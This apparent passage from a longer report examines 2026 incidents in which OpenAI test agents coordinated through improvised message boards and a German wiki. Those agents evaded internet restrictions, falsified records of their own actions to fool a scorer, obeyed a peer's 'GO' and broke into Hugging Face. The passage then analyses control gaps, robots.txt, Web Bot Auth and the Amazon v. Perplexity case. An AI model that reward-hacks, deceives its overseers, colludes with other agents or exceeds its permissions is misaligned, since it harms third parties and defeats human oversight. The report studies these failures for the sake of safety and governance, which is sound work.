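| UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests | The public web | A simulated network | Not spelled out |
| Irregular's hacking tests | A simulated environment | The same environment | Nobody outside it |

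### The Hugging Face incident

The first signs of trouble came two months before the attack, while OpenAI was training research models it did not plan to release. On 8 May, according to OpenAI, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could reach only through the internet. It tried to get online and failed. Four days later, another agent needed a missing protein database file and left a note in the package service asking other agents to upload it. Agents began finding such notes on 13 May and adding their own. By 26 May, some had reached the internet, partly by using information from these notes.

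An internal OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents using the package service as a message board, but the on-call responders advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents' heavy use crashed the service on 4 July. OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service, which also erased the messages. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board or realize how much the agents were communicating, and testing resumed on 7 July.

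The tests used ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems. In each, an agent has to exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these problems and intended each one to work alone.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of the next six days. METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible problem started a new message board. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

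The agents soon divided the work among themselves. One, listed as PHASEONE[big] in the partly redacted report, sent about 10% of all work assignments on the board during its active periods. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on to others. Some recruited agents with little budget left, persuading them to try experiments that could ruin their own tasks. The agents also developed signals such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with each other, though these did not always work.

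Most of this effort went into cheating. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the flag for any problem without solving it. However, some had read the published description of ExploitGym and believed that the scoring system would also check how they had obtained the flag. They spent days looking for a way to deceive it, and about 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained falsified records of the agents' own actions. This project led to the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents hoped to find other ExploitGym runs that would show how the scoring worked.

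The agents gained nothing by trying to evade the check, because OpenAI's version of the test did not include it. The flags they already had would have earned full marks.

On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials that users had exposed online, and shared them on the board. The break-in began the next day and involved about 700 agents. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials for its production systems, along with limited internal data. Many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and Hugging Face cut off the rest on 13 July. Agents then turned back to OpenAI's network and gained administrator access to a research cluster.

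Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July it connected the attack to its own agents, a week after the attack ended.

METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period they could examine and could redact non-public information. They relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, so METR's percentages are rough. Its counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable because they are based on a copy of the message board.

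### Why the agents did it

OpenAI attributes the incident partly to reward hacking, in which an agent earns a good score in a way its developers did not intend. Training had sometimes encouraged this. In one case, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. Attempts to probe computer systems in this way became more common during one of the training runs for the main model in the attack.

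The agents also rarely gave up. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym problems, and some of those may have no solution. These problems made up 22% of the test but 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved problem was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that an OpenAI model had solved. Agents that were allowed more reasoning were also more likely to join the board. An agent with an easier way to stop, such as credit for reporting that a task was impossible, might not have looked for help.

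OpenAI and METR explain the attack somewhat differently. OpenAI describes attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver, while METR found that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scoring system. METR's explanation fits the days of the attack better, because the agents could already produce the flags by then. OpenAI's explanation fits the earlier searches, in which agents looked for answers.

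Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began quickly took part. METR found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought the research would be useful and were inclined to help their peers. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on as though it had received permission.

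As in Vaid's experiments on cheating, some agents resisted peer influence. Some read the board and left, including one that reasoned, "clearly unethical. We won't." Another agent proposed politely emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, and a reply on the board forbade it as improper. By then the wider group had gone well beyond its assigned tasks, so its scruples were inconsistent at best.

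### The German wiki

The second large case involved agents that had permission to use the web. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, which Sydney Von Arx and three other researchers published on collusion.wiki on 4 September, documents roughly 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Most were on DSEwiki, a German-language wiki for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers, some from the Nightingale Collective, had gone looking for stray agents after the Hugging Face attack.

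These agents had to look up facts on the web under time limits, usually for five questions per task. In one example, the agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question and then a long break, but very little time for each later question. Answers that other agents had already found were therefore very useful. OpenAI allowed the agents to read the web but not to write to it. The agents found a way to write to it anyway, and used the wiki to pool answers and share ways around their restrictions.

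Agents first posted on the site on 24 May. A human moderator began clearing up the pages in early June, but activity jumped on 16 June. In *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, Willison (2026) puts the next week's total at about 13,000 edits. On 19 June, an agent noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and made a backup whose name began with ZZZ. Agents also impersonated the site's moderators.

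Visitors from internet addresses connected to OpenAI arrived on 21 June, and the edits almost stopped the next day. The researchers infer that OpenAI had found the board and intervened. After the researchers' report, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not made the episode public at the time, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

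*OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* reports that the posts carried 3,700 different names that agents had given themselves. The number of agents could be higher or lower, because one agent could use several names and several agents could share one. The researchers had only the posts, not the private reasoning that METR could read, so they know less about why these agents acted as they did. They think these agents were probably a different group from the one that attacked Hugging Face.

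More sites soon turned up. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites*, reports at least 12, among them a high-school teacher's chemistry wiki, which agents edited nearly 30 times. On simple text-sharing sites, agents exchanged more than 100 messages about a question on cancer statistics in Iowa. Others used other people's access keys, which had been left exposed online, to get public crime figures from an FBI site.

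By late September, OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties about its models' activity. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) adds that agents had sent training and evaluation data to outside services, and that OpenAI was removing user images from hosting sites. These cases matter for containment because browsing agents caused trouble without needing to break into anything. A stray edit is far less serious than a stolen credential, but someone still has to find and fix it.

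### Incidents during outside tests

Organisations that test models for developers had trouble too. OpenAI (2026) describes an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute that began on 25 July. Agents had to break into three connected simulated environments, and the institute gave them live internet access to download tools. It told them which simulated systems they could attack, but not what they could do on the open internet.

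The institute identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two of them, and another lab's models were responsible for the other 17. In one of the two, GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with outside companies and used an access token that the other lab's agent had left in public. Security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity about an hour after detecting it. In August, the institute published its own account, which concerned Anthropic's Mythos 5.

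The testing company Irregular told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the test connected. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and the model attacked the real one, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. This was a failure of containment, but the model had not tried to escape. A better-behaved model might have done the same, since the real site looked like the assigned target from inside the test.

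Anthropic made its own disclosure in July, involving three organisations. SC Media UK's *OpenAI-Hugging Face* discusses it with OpenAI's disclosure as a lesson for company security chiefs. Another 2026 incident involved an Australian government website.

### Peers that delegated without spawning

OpenAI's testing system, rather than other agents, had started most of the 1,200 agents on the message board. It started each in its own sandbox, and many had different problems to solve. PHASEONE[big] could assign work to hundreds of agents, but it had not created them and had no authority over them.

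Controls designed for agent trees would therefore have done little. A ban on spawning would have left all 1,200 agents running. A token budget for each tree would have capped each agent separately, and the agents could still have pooled the work of many separate runs while each stayed within its budget. Ending PHASEONE[big] would not have stopped any of its recruits.

The board also allowed work to outlast the agents that did it. The agent that started the board passed its research to PHASEONE[big], which arrived about ten hours later with the same problem. Others arranged for information about the scoring system to reach the board after their runs had ended. If an operator had stopped every agent but left the messages in place, the next batch could have built on the earlier work. OpenAI erased the messages in July, but agents running on a model that had trained while the first board existed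 soon built another. That model was behind most of the later activity.

Attenuation means that an agent cannot grant authority it lacks, so "GO" from a peer should have had no more force than an instruction on a hotel's web page. Nobody was enforcing this rule, and the agents that obeyed "GO" made much the same mistake as the agent Ash, which took orders from a stranger who was using its owner's name.

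Separately started agents can also affect each other without cooperating. GPT-5.6 Sol picked up the token that another lab's agent had left behind, although the two agents had no common parent, developer or plan. Neither company could have stopped both agents by itself. In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, OpenAI ran every agent and could have halted them all once it understood what was happening.

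### Whether training to delegate was to blame

OpenAI still sees a connection with spawning. It trains its frontier models to start a small number of subagents, divide work among them and exchange messages through an official tool. It believes some models learned from this training that working with other agents helps, and so looked for agents to work with even when OpenAI had not provided the tool.

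A review of training records lends this some support. OpenAI found rare cases in which agents without the tool cooperated through improvised channels. Typically, one agent left a note for its own later use or to test a system, and another agent found the note and inferred that other agents were present. Training reinforced cooperation where it helped with the task.

The agents' readiness to sacrifice themselves also fits OpenAI's explanation. A habit of treating other agents as teammates would explain why they risked their own tasks so that strangers could learn how the scoring worked. An agent that cared only about its own score would have little reason to do so. But METR found that recruiters often approached agents that were running out of budget or that believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the flag too early. These agents had little to lose, so their willingness to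 help is weaker evidence for the explanation.

A rival explanation does not involve delegation. Agents with hard tasks and a shared place to store text might discover each other by accident, find each other's answers useful and earn higher rewards. Ordinary training would then strengthen the habit, even in a model that had never learned to use subagents. OpenAI's measurements are consistent with this explanation. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, while more serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. That could mean agents were learning which kinds of communication earned higher rewards.

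The best test of OpenAI's explanation would be to train two otherwise similar models, one with multi-agent training and one without, and compare how often each seeks out other agents. OpenAI's published evidence is a retrospective review of training runs, and METR did not examine how the behaviour arose. The explanation is still a hypothesis, though it is plausible and OpenAI has data that outsiders lack.

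Even if this explanation is right, it suggests only that teaching a model to delegate can change how it behaves when it is alone, which is a narrower worry than the one people usually have about spawning. Removing the spawning tool from a finished product would not undo that change. The incident also does not show that a trip agent with three children is likely to assemble a swarm, meaning many agents that work at once and influence one another, whether or not one created the rest. OpenAI is now building training exercises that teach models to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them, which is a sensible response under either explanation.

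Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI (2026) raises the broader concern that more capable agents will increasingly find ways to create their own communication systems and form temporary groups. This would apply even to agents whose developers never let them create other agents. Shared services such as package stores, caches and public wikis would then be as important for deployers to watch as the tool for creating agents.

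### "Rogue" agents and reduced safeguards

Many reporters and commentators call these agents "rogue". The word appears in the headline of Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, wants developers to be required to disclose all "rogue AI activity". OpenAI prefers "misaligned", which usually means that a model's behaviour departs from what its developers or users intended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first saw the attack mainly as a security issue and only later as a misalignment issue. OpenAI also coined the term "agent spam" for unwanted posts on other people's sites. Willison uses both "rogue agents" and "accidental cyberattack" in one article.

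"Unauthorised" is a better word than "rogue" or "accidental" for both the Hugging Face attack and the wiki posts, because it describes what the agents did without guessing at their motives. "Rogue" suggests that the agents turned on their developer to pursue their own aims, and there is little evidence of that. They were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had set, and in the cases METR saw, they falsified records to fool an automated scorer, not people. But some drifted far from the test. One described itself as having "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work, and many knew they were acting outside their instructions. "Accidental" is too mild for the Hugging Face attack because the agents planned it, although nobody at OpenAI intended it. "Rogue" fits worst in Irregular's case, where the model apparently thought it was following instructions.

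Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that some observers call the Hugging Face attack the first real-world "loss-of-control scenario". Booth adds that the immediate consequences were limited. OpenAI did lose control for several days, in the sense that nobody there was directing the attack or knew of it. It regained control once staff understood the situation, and the loss lasted so long mainly because they had failed to notice the attack.

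OpenAI also stresses that the agents ran with reduced safeguards. It had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity so that it could measure the models' full hacking ability. The tests also lacked the standing instructions and automatic reviews that its products use, and nobody had connected the monitors that read a model's reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute had also disabled cyber filters for its tests.

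In a later experiment, OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, which matters for judging the risk from a consumer product. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

Neither figure shows that the problem is solved. If the hundredfold reduction had applied evenly to the 700 attackers, seven would have remained, and one agent was enough to find the credentials and share them. OpenAI also improved its monitors after learning how to spot this behaviour, so they might be worse at detecting something new. Even successful detection would not have been enough without a decision to act on it, as the alert of 27 June showed.

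Tests also normally run with reduced safeguards, often on models more capable than any on sale. An incident in a laboratory can still damage a company outside it. The wiki case is harder to attribute to the special conditions of hacking tests because, as Mowshowitz points out, those agents had ordinary, harmless search tasks. Stricter rules for hacking tests would not have prevented the agents from creating the pages that the wiki's moderator spent part of June deleting.

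## Website rules for automated visitors

The German wiki's moderator could delete pages only after agents had written them. Most site owners would rather set rules in advance, and since 1994 they have been able to do so for web crawlers with a robots.txt file.

### The robots.txt file

A crawler is a program that follows links from page to page and collects what it finds, usually for a search engine. Illyes recounts in *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol* that Martijn Koster came up with a remedy when crawlers were overwhelming his website. The owner puts a text file called robots.txt at the top level of the site, and a crawler reads it before requesting anything else. Search engines adopted the idea, and it worked as an informal standard for more than 20 years. In 2022 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published a formal version by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, *Robots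 Exclusion Protocol* (RFC 9309).

A hotel's file might look like this:

```
User-agent: TripBot
Disallow: /account/

User-agent: *
Disallow: /search/
```

The first line of each group names a robot, and the next line gives a path that robot should avoid. TripBot should stay out of the account pages. The asterisk covers every robot the file doesn't name, so all the others should avoid the search pages. Because TripBot has its own group, it can ignore the second one, which may surprise an owner who meant the search rule to apply to every robot.

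Under the standard, a crawler may read the whole site if the file does not exist, but it must treat the whole site as off limits if the hotel's server breaks down and cannot deliver the file.

These rules don't restrain a robot that ignores the file. Koster and colleagues state that the rules are not a form of access authorisation, and the hotel's server will still send its search pages to any robot that requests them. An owner who wants to block robots needs a login page or a server that refuses certain visitors. Some agents try to get around such barriers too. *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation* (Sabin, 2026) describes one that was looking for Canadian divorce records from the early 1900s, ran into obstacles and started testing for security flaws.

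### Ten polite children

Koster's convention was for programs that read web pages. A rule in robots.txt consists of a robot's name and a path, so the hotel can ask robots to stay out of its checkout pages, but it can't ask them to book no more than one room or to leave reviewing to human guests. It also can't name a child agent that a parent will create next week, so it has to rely on the asterisk, which covers any robot the file doesn't name.

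Companies disagree about whether robots.txt applies when an agent fetches a page because a user asked for it. Those who think it doesn't compare the agent to a browser. Nobody expects Chrome to check robots.txt before opening a link its user clicked, and an agent that opens one hotel's page on request is doing much the same job. The comparison is convincing for one page but weaker if the request leads a parent agent to create ten children that read 400 pages between them, because the hotel's site then gets traffic very like the crawling Koster complained about.

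Speed limits have a similar gap. RFC 9309 has no rule about how fast a robot may send requests, so site owners set limits on their servers, usually per visitor. Suppose the hotel allows each visitor one request a second, and the trip agent's ten children run on ten cloud machines with separate internet addresses. The site can then receive ten requests a second, or 36,000 an hour, without any child exceeding the limit. A tree of 156 agents running the same way would send 156 requests a second.

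If the child agents share one internet address, a website's server may count them as a single visitor and block them all, along with anyone else using that address.

The remedy is to divide the permitted request rate among the child agents, as with the £600. Ten children with a joint allowance of one request a second could each send one every ten seconds. The harness can enforce this because it tracks which agents belong to the tree, but the hotel can't unless something in the requests links the agents to each other.

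### How a site can tell whose agent it faces

Browsers normally send their name and version with each request, in a label called the user-agent string. An honest agent can put its own name there, but Meunier and Major (2026) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that anyone can copy another agent's string. An agent may also have an innocent reason to present itself as Chromium, the software Chrome is built on, since some pages won't display properly otherwise. Some companies also publish lists of the internet addresses their agents use. But an address on a rented cloud machine has several layers of ownership, so a list does little to prove who is using it.

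Meunier, of Cloudflare, and Major, of Google, propose signing requests instead, in a draft that belongs to the IETF's Web Bot Auth working group. Under the draft, the company behind an agent publishes a public key at a web address and keeps the matching private key secret. The agent's software signs each request with the private key. The signature covers the name of the site being visited, so nobody can reuse it on another site. The site fetches the public key and checks the signature. It can then allow, limit or block everything signed under that web address, much as it now does with IP addresses.

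A valid signature proves that somebody holding the key signed the request, but not that the agent is harmless or that its user authorised the purchase. An agent can also abandon its web address and set up another, and Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this. They designed the system to let honest agents identify themselves to sites.

Web Bot Auth is still a draft. The working group has adopted it and intends it to become a standard, but the version of 1 September 2026 expires on 5 March 2027 unless the group updates or replaces it.

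A Web Bot Auth signature ordinarily identifies the company that published the key. It does not identify any of the four things that Otsuka and colleagues distinguish: the model, the agent (a model with particular instructions, tools and credentials), the workload (one running instance of the agent) and the authority that somebody has delegated to it. Thousands of workloads can run from the same configuration at once.

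| What the site receives | The company | The user | The child agent |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| User-agent string | If the label is honest | No | Only if the child has its own honest label |
| Internet address | Sometimes, from published lists | Sometimes, from a home connection | Not if the children share an address |
| Web Bot Auth signature | Normally | No | Only with its own key and web address |
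| Login to a customer's account | No | Yes, the account holder | No |

Meunier and Major recommend separate keys for agents that a developer wants sites to distinguish, so a company could give the hotel child its own key. That would be practical for a few long-lived agents but clumsy for children that exist for three minutes. Their draft also warns against tying a key to an individual person, because sites could use it to track that person. It doesn't cover delegation, so a site trying to trace a child back to the traveller would need something like the signed delegation chains described earlier.

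Signing therefore doesn't solve the problem of the ten polite children. If they all sign under one company's web address, the site can count them together, but only along with every other customer of that company. A limit of one request a second would be far too strict for a company with a million customers, and a limit generous enough for all of them would never catch one traveller's ten children. IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) is a draft that would give each signing agent a public card stating its identity, purpose and the request rate that sites should expect. The card would help a hotel plan for traffic, but it wouldn't separate one user's agent tree from another's.

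If a persistent copy of an agent takes the private signing key to a rented server, its requests will still pass the check. The company can delete the key from its published list, and sites will reject the copy once they fetch the new list, but they will also reject every other agent that uses the key. It would be safer for the harness to sign requests, so that no agent holds the key.

### How many agents identify themselves

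A site can't count the agents it doesn't recognise, so its logs tend to overstate the share of agents that comply with its rules. Suppose 1,000 agents visit under their own names and 950 obey robots.txt. The site's records would show 95% compliance. If another 1,000 agents visited disguised as Chrome and ignored the file, the real figure would be 47.5%.

Signatures do not yet make the count much easier. Meunier and Major write that many agents identify themselves through user-agent strings or published addresses, but that most web requests carry no signature. They add that a missing signature does not show whether the sender is a person, an agent built without knowledge of the draft, or an agent avoiding identification.

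The better evidence concerns particular products, and much of it comes from Amazon, which has an interest in the matter. In *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Constantin (2026) reports that Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, from its store in September. One of Amazon's objections was that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, a complaint it had already made about Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity. Two products can't show how common this is, but both come from prominent companies that a site can find and sue, and smaller developers have less reason to identify their agents.

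### Amazon v. Perplexity

Comet's AI feature, the Assistant, can log in to a user's Amazon account and buy things when the user asks. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that the Assistant works from screenshots and receives instructions from Perplexity's servers.

Amazon's conditions of use, which its customers accept, require AI agents to act openly. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products would not be allowed in the store. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block Comet's Assistant. According to Amazon's account in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity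 released an update that got round it. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of concealing the Assistant's activity by presenting Comet as Google Chrome.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under a Californian law and the similar federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, which forbids people to access a computer without authorisation. In a statement quoted by Insurance Journal (2025), Amazon argued that a trespass is no less unlawful because it "involves code rather than a lockpick". Perplexity called Amazon's threats bullying and said they endangered users' freedom to choose an assistant. On appeal, it added that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" shoppers with advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*).

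On 9 March 2026, a district court in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the court found Amazon had not authorised the access, and that permission from Amazon's customers made no difference. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, put the order on hold on 17 March, the day it was due to take effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

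On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. McCarthy (2026) explains the court's reasoning in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. The act applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, and the judges held that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They therefore concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's servers, from the user's own computer. They also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's interpretation could make criminals of ordinary people who use agents.

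Amazon asked the court on 18 August to reconsider. MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* quotes Amazon's complaint that the ruling had "degraded website owners’ ability to set the terms" on which agents may enter secure systems. MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reports that the Software & Information Industry Association supported Amazon, arguing that the judges had overlooked evidence of how much control Perplexity had over the Assistant. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

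The case then returned to the district court. Constantin reports that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law instead of hacking law. The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers showed. The rulings so far concern only the temporary order, so they do not settle whether Perplexity broke any law.

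### Whose permission counts

In the August ruling, the judges decided that the user was the visitor, which let them avoid the question of whether a user's permission can stand in for the site's.

An earlier Ninth Circuit case shows the difference. Power Ventures ran a service that gathered people's social-network accounts in one place, and it entered Facebook accounts with their owners' consent. It carried on after Facebook told it to stop, and in 2016 the court held that the owners' consent was not enough once Facebook had refused. McCarthy notes that the August judges distinguished this decision from Comet's case without overruling it, so it still stands. A company that enters a site itself apparently still needs the site's permission.

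A user who is the one accessing a site must still follow its rules. The judges noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Customers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a notice, quoted by Constantin, that an unauthorised agent's continued access "violates Amazon’s Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed". Contract law normally governs such breaches. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* argues that hacking law no longer covers them since *Van Buren*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision that narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. On that reading, a traveller who breaks the terms risks a closed account or a civil claim rather than a possible criminal charge.

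The courts did not discuss child agents, but their reasoning suggests that a child's position depends on where it runs. If the trip agent works in the traveller's own browser and starts a hotel child in another tab, the child looks like a second tool used by the same person. If the child runs on the developer's servers, those servers contact the hotel's site instead of the traveller's computer. According to Wilson Sonsini, such a direct connection between the developer and the site could change the result. ChatGPT Work already runs its agents on OpenAI's machines.

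Spawning can therefore move a visit from one legal category to the other without the traveller noticing. For example, the parent agent might book the flight through the browser and hand the hotel to a child in the cloud because that is faster. A persistent copy is even harder to classify. Ropes & Gray describe an Assistant as depending on the user's direction and unable to operate independently. A copy that keeps checking fares for weeks after the user has closed the laptop does not fit that description.

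Under attenuation, the traveller can pass on only the permission the hotel granted. If the hotel lets customers use agents, the traveller can authorise the trip agent, which can then authorise a child agent. If the hotel's terms forbid agents, the traveller has no permission to pass on to the trip agent or any agent it creates.

The ruling also leaves open how much a company may do before it counts as the visitor itself. In comments published with McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman recalls *Ticketmaster v. RMG*, a 2007 case about software for buying up concert tickets. The facts are unclear, but as Goldman reads them, ticket brokers ran the software and RMG relayed their requests through many internet addresses to make them harder to block. Ticketmaster won on several legal theories. A developer that spread ten child agents across ten addresses to stay under a site's limit would look much like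 RMG, no matter who typed the original request.

### Exclusion, choice and privacy

Sites have several reasons to exclude agents, some better than others. The oldest is load, which harms other visitors as well as the site's owner. Security is another good reason. Amazon says that Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials, though Meta replies that they go into secure storage and that Muse can't see them. The commercial reason is weaker. Constantin reports that Amazon objects to agents bypassing the personalised parts of its shopping pages, which shoppers might well consider a benefit.

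Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which deal openly with the restaurants and airlines they order from and accept refusals. The comparison fits a company that builds its business on another company's shop better than it fits the trip agent, because the traveller is the hotel's own customer and is choosing how to fill in its form. People already use screen readers and password managers on websites without the owners' approval.

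A broad right to exclude would also affect people who aren't shopping. The Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) describes a brief, filed with the American Civil Liberties Union, warning that Amazon's interpretation of hacking law would discourage journalism and research in the public interest. Goldman warns that strict terms of service could also expose people to serious legal trouble for failing to check that they were allowed to visit a site. But Goldman accepts that site operators need some legal power to fend off hostile visitors, and expects them to claim more than they need.

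Privacy limits the identification a site should be able to demand. A site could best enforce a fair request limit with an identifier that links every agent in a traveller's tree. But if every hotel and airline received the same identifier, they could also link the traveller's searches and perhaps raise the price for someone plainly committed to a date. An identifier that differed from site to site and expired with the trip would allow the limit without most of the tracking, but Web Bot Auth does not provide one.

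Under a reasonable compromise, agents would disclose that they are automated and which company runs them, while the user would stay anonymous until a purchase requires a name. But disclosure currently helps sites block agents, as the dispute over Comet's user-agent string showed. An agent that identifies itself may be turned away while one posing as Chrome gets in. Honest agents will probably remain at a disadvantage until sites offer them something in return, such as a higher request limit or a checkout without CAPTCHAs.

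## Who is liable for what a created agent does

If a child agent books a hotel for the wrong dates, somebody has to bear the cost. A person or company is liable for a loss if a court can order them to pay for it. Courts have long dealt with people who act through other people or through machines, so they may not need new law to handle agents that create other agents.

### The argument that existing law is enough

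The case for leaving the law alone has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Software is not a legal person, so it cannot be liable for anything.
2. What software does therefore counts as the act of whoever uses or supplies it.
3. A child agent is more software, so whoever answers for the parent answers for the child.
4. Somebody therefore answers for every agent in a tree, and spawning leaves no gap.

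Desai and Riedl (2026) are similarly optimistic about AI agents in general. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, they argue that existing technical and legal controls are adequate, provided developers keep improving how well agents act on their users' wishes.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who bears legal responsibility for it. They call this the "legal attribution gap" and propose registering agents under identified people or companies.

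### Software cannot be the defendant

The traveller can't usefully sue the trip agent, because a program owns nothing and owes no legal duties. The best-known attempt to treat a program as legally separate from its owner failed. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly indicated that Moffatt could claim the discount after the trip, and the airline later refused to pay it.

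In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected what it took to be the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave wrong information. But it would be odd if an airline could escape liability by having its chatbot start a second one that gave the same wrong answer.

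Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused it autonomously. They may still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, that something else caused it, or that another party shares the blame.

Desai and Riedl warn that treating software as a person could produce new liability shields. A company could, for example, make each child agent a separate legal entity with no assets, leaving victims to sue that agent. Software is not currently a legal person, and this risk is a reason not to make it one.

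### Two tickets for one passenger

The second premise is also strong for contracts. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that nearly every American state has adopted, covers "electronic agents", programs that people use to start or answer transactions without reviewing each one. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no one knew what the programs were doing or saw the terms.

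Suppose the child agent booking the flight is slow to report. The trip agent assumes it has failed and starts a replacement, and each child buys a £280 non-refundable ticket. Under section 14, the traveller probably has two contracts and owes £560. The traveller's own program made this mistake, and the act lets people escape only some mistakes that an individual makes while dealing with somebody else's program, such as typing 11 tickets instead of one.

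The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a more flexible model law on automated contracting in 2024. Under this law, unless the parties agree otherwise, an automated system's action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. However, the other party cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it.

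This could help the traveller if both child agents bought seats on the same flight from the same airline. Two tickets in one passenger's name, bought minutes apart, look like a mistake, and the airline's system could easily check for them. If the child agents bought from different airlines, neither airline would have reason to suspect a problem, and both contracts would stand. The model law also has no legal force until a country enacts it.

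The £600 limit doesn't necessarily protect the traveller either. Agency law recognises apparent authority, which exists when something a principal did leads an outsider to reasonably believe that someone may act for the principal. A traveller who gives the trip agent a working card has given the airline some reason to believe the purchase is genuine. By analogy, a private spending limit would not undo a sale to an airline that never saw the limit.

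The traveller might recover the wasted £280 from the company that supplied the trip agent. In Britain, a business that provides a service to a consumer must use reasonable care and skill, and it can't remove that duty through its terms. Starting a replacement agent without first stopping the original looks careless. But many companies would dispute who made the mistake, and few travellers would go to court over £280. Desai and Riedl mention a company founder who simply honoured the prices his AI tools had wrongly quoted to customers.

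### When one agent appoints another

The law already has rules for human agents who delegate their work. The main American summary of these rules is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which guides courts but is not a statute. Section 3.15, reproduced in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), defines a subagent as a person whom an agent appoints to do work that the agent has agreed to do for the principal. The agent needs authority to appoint a subagent and is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does.

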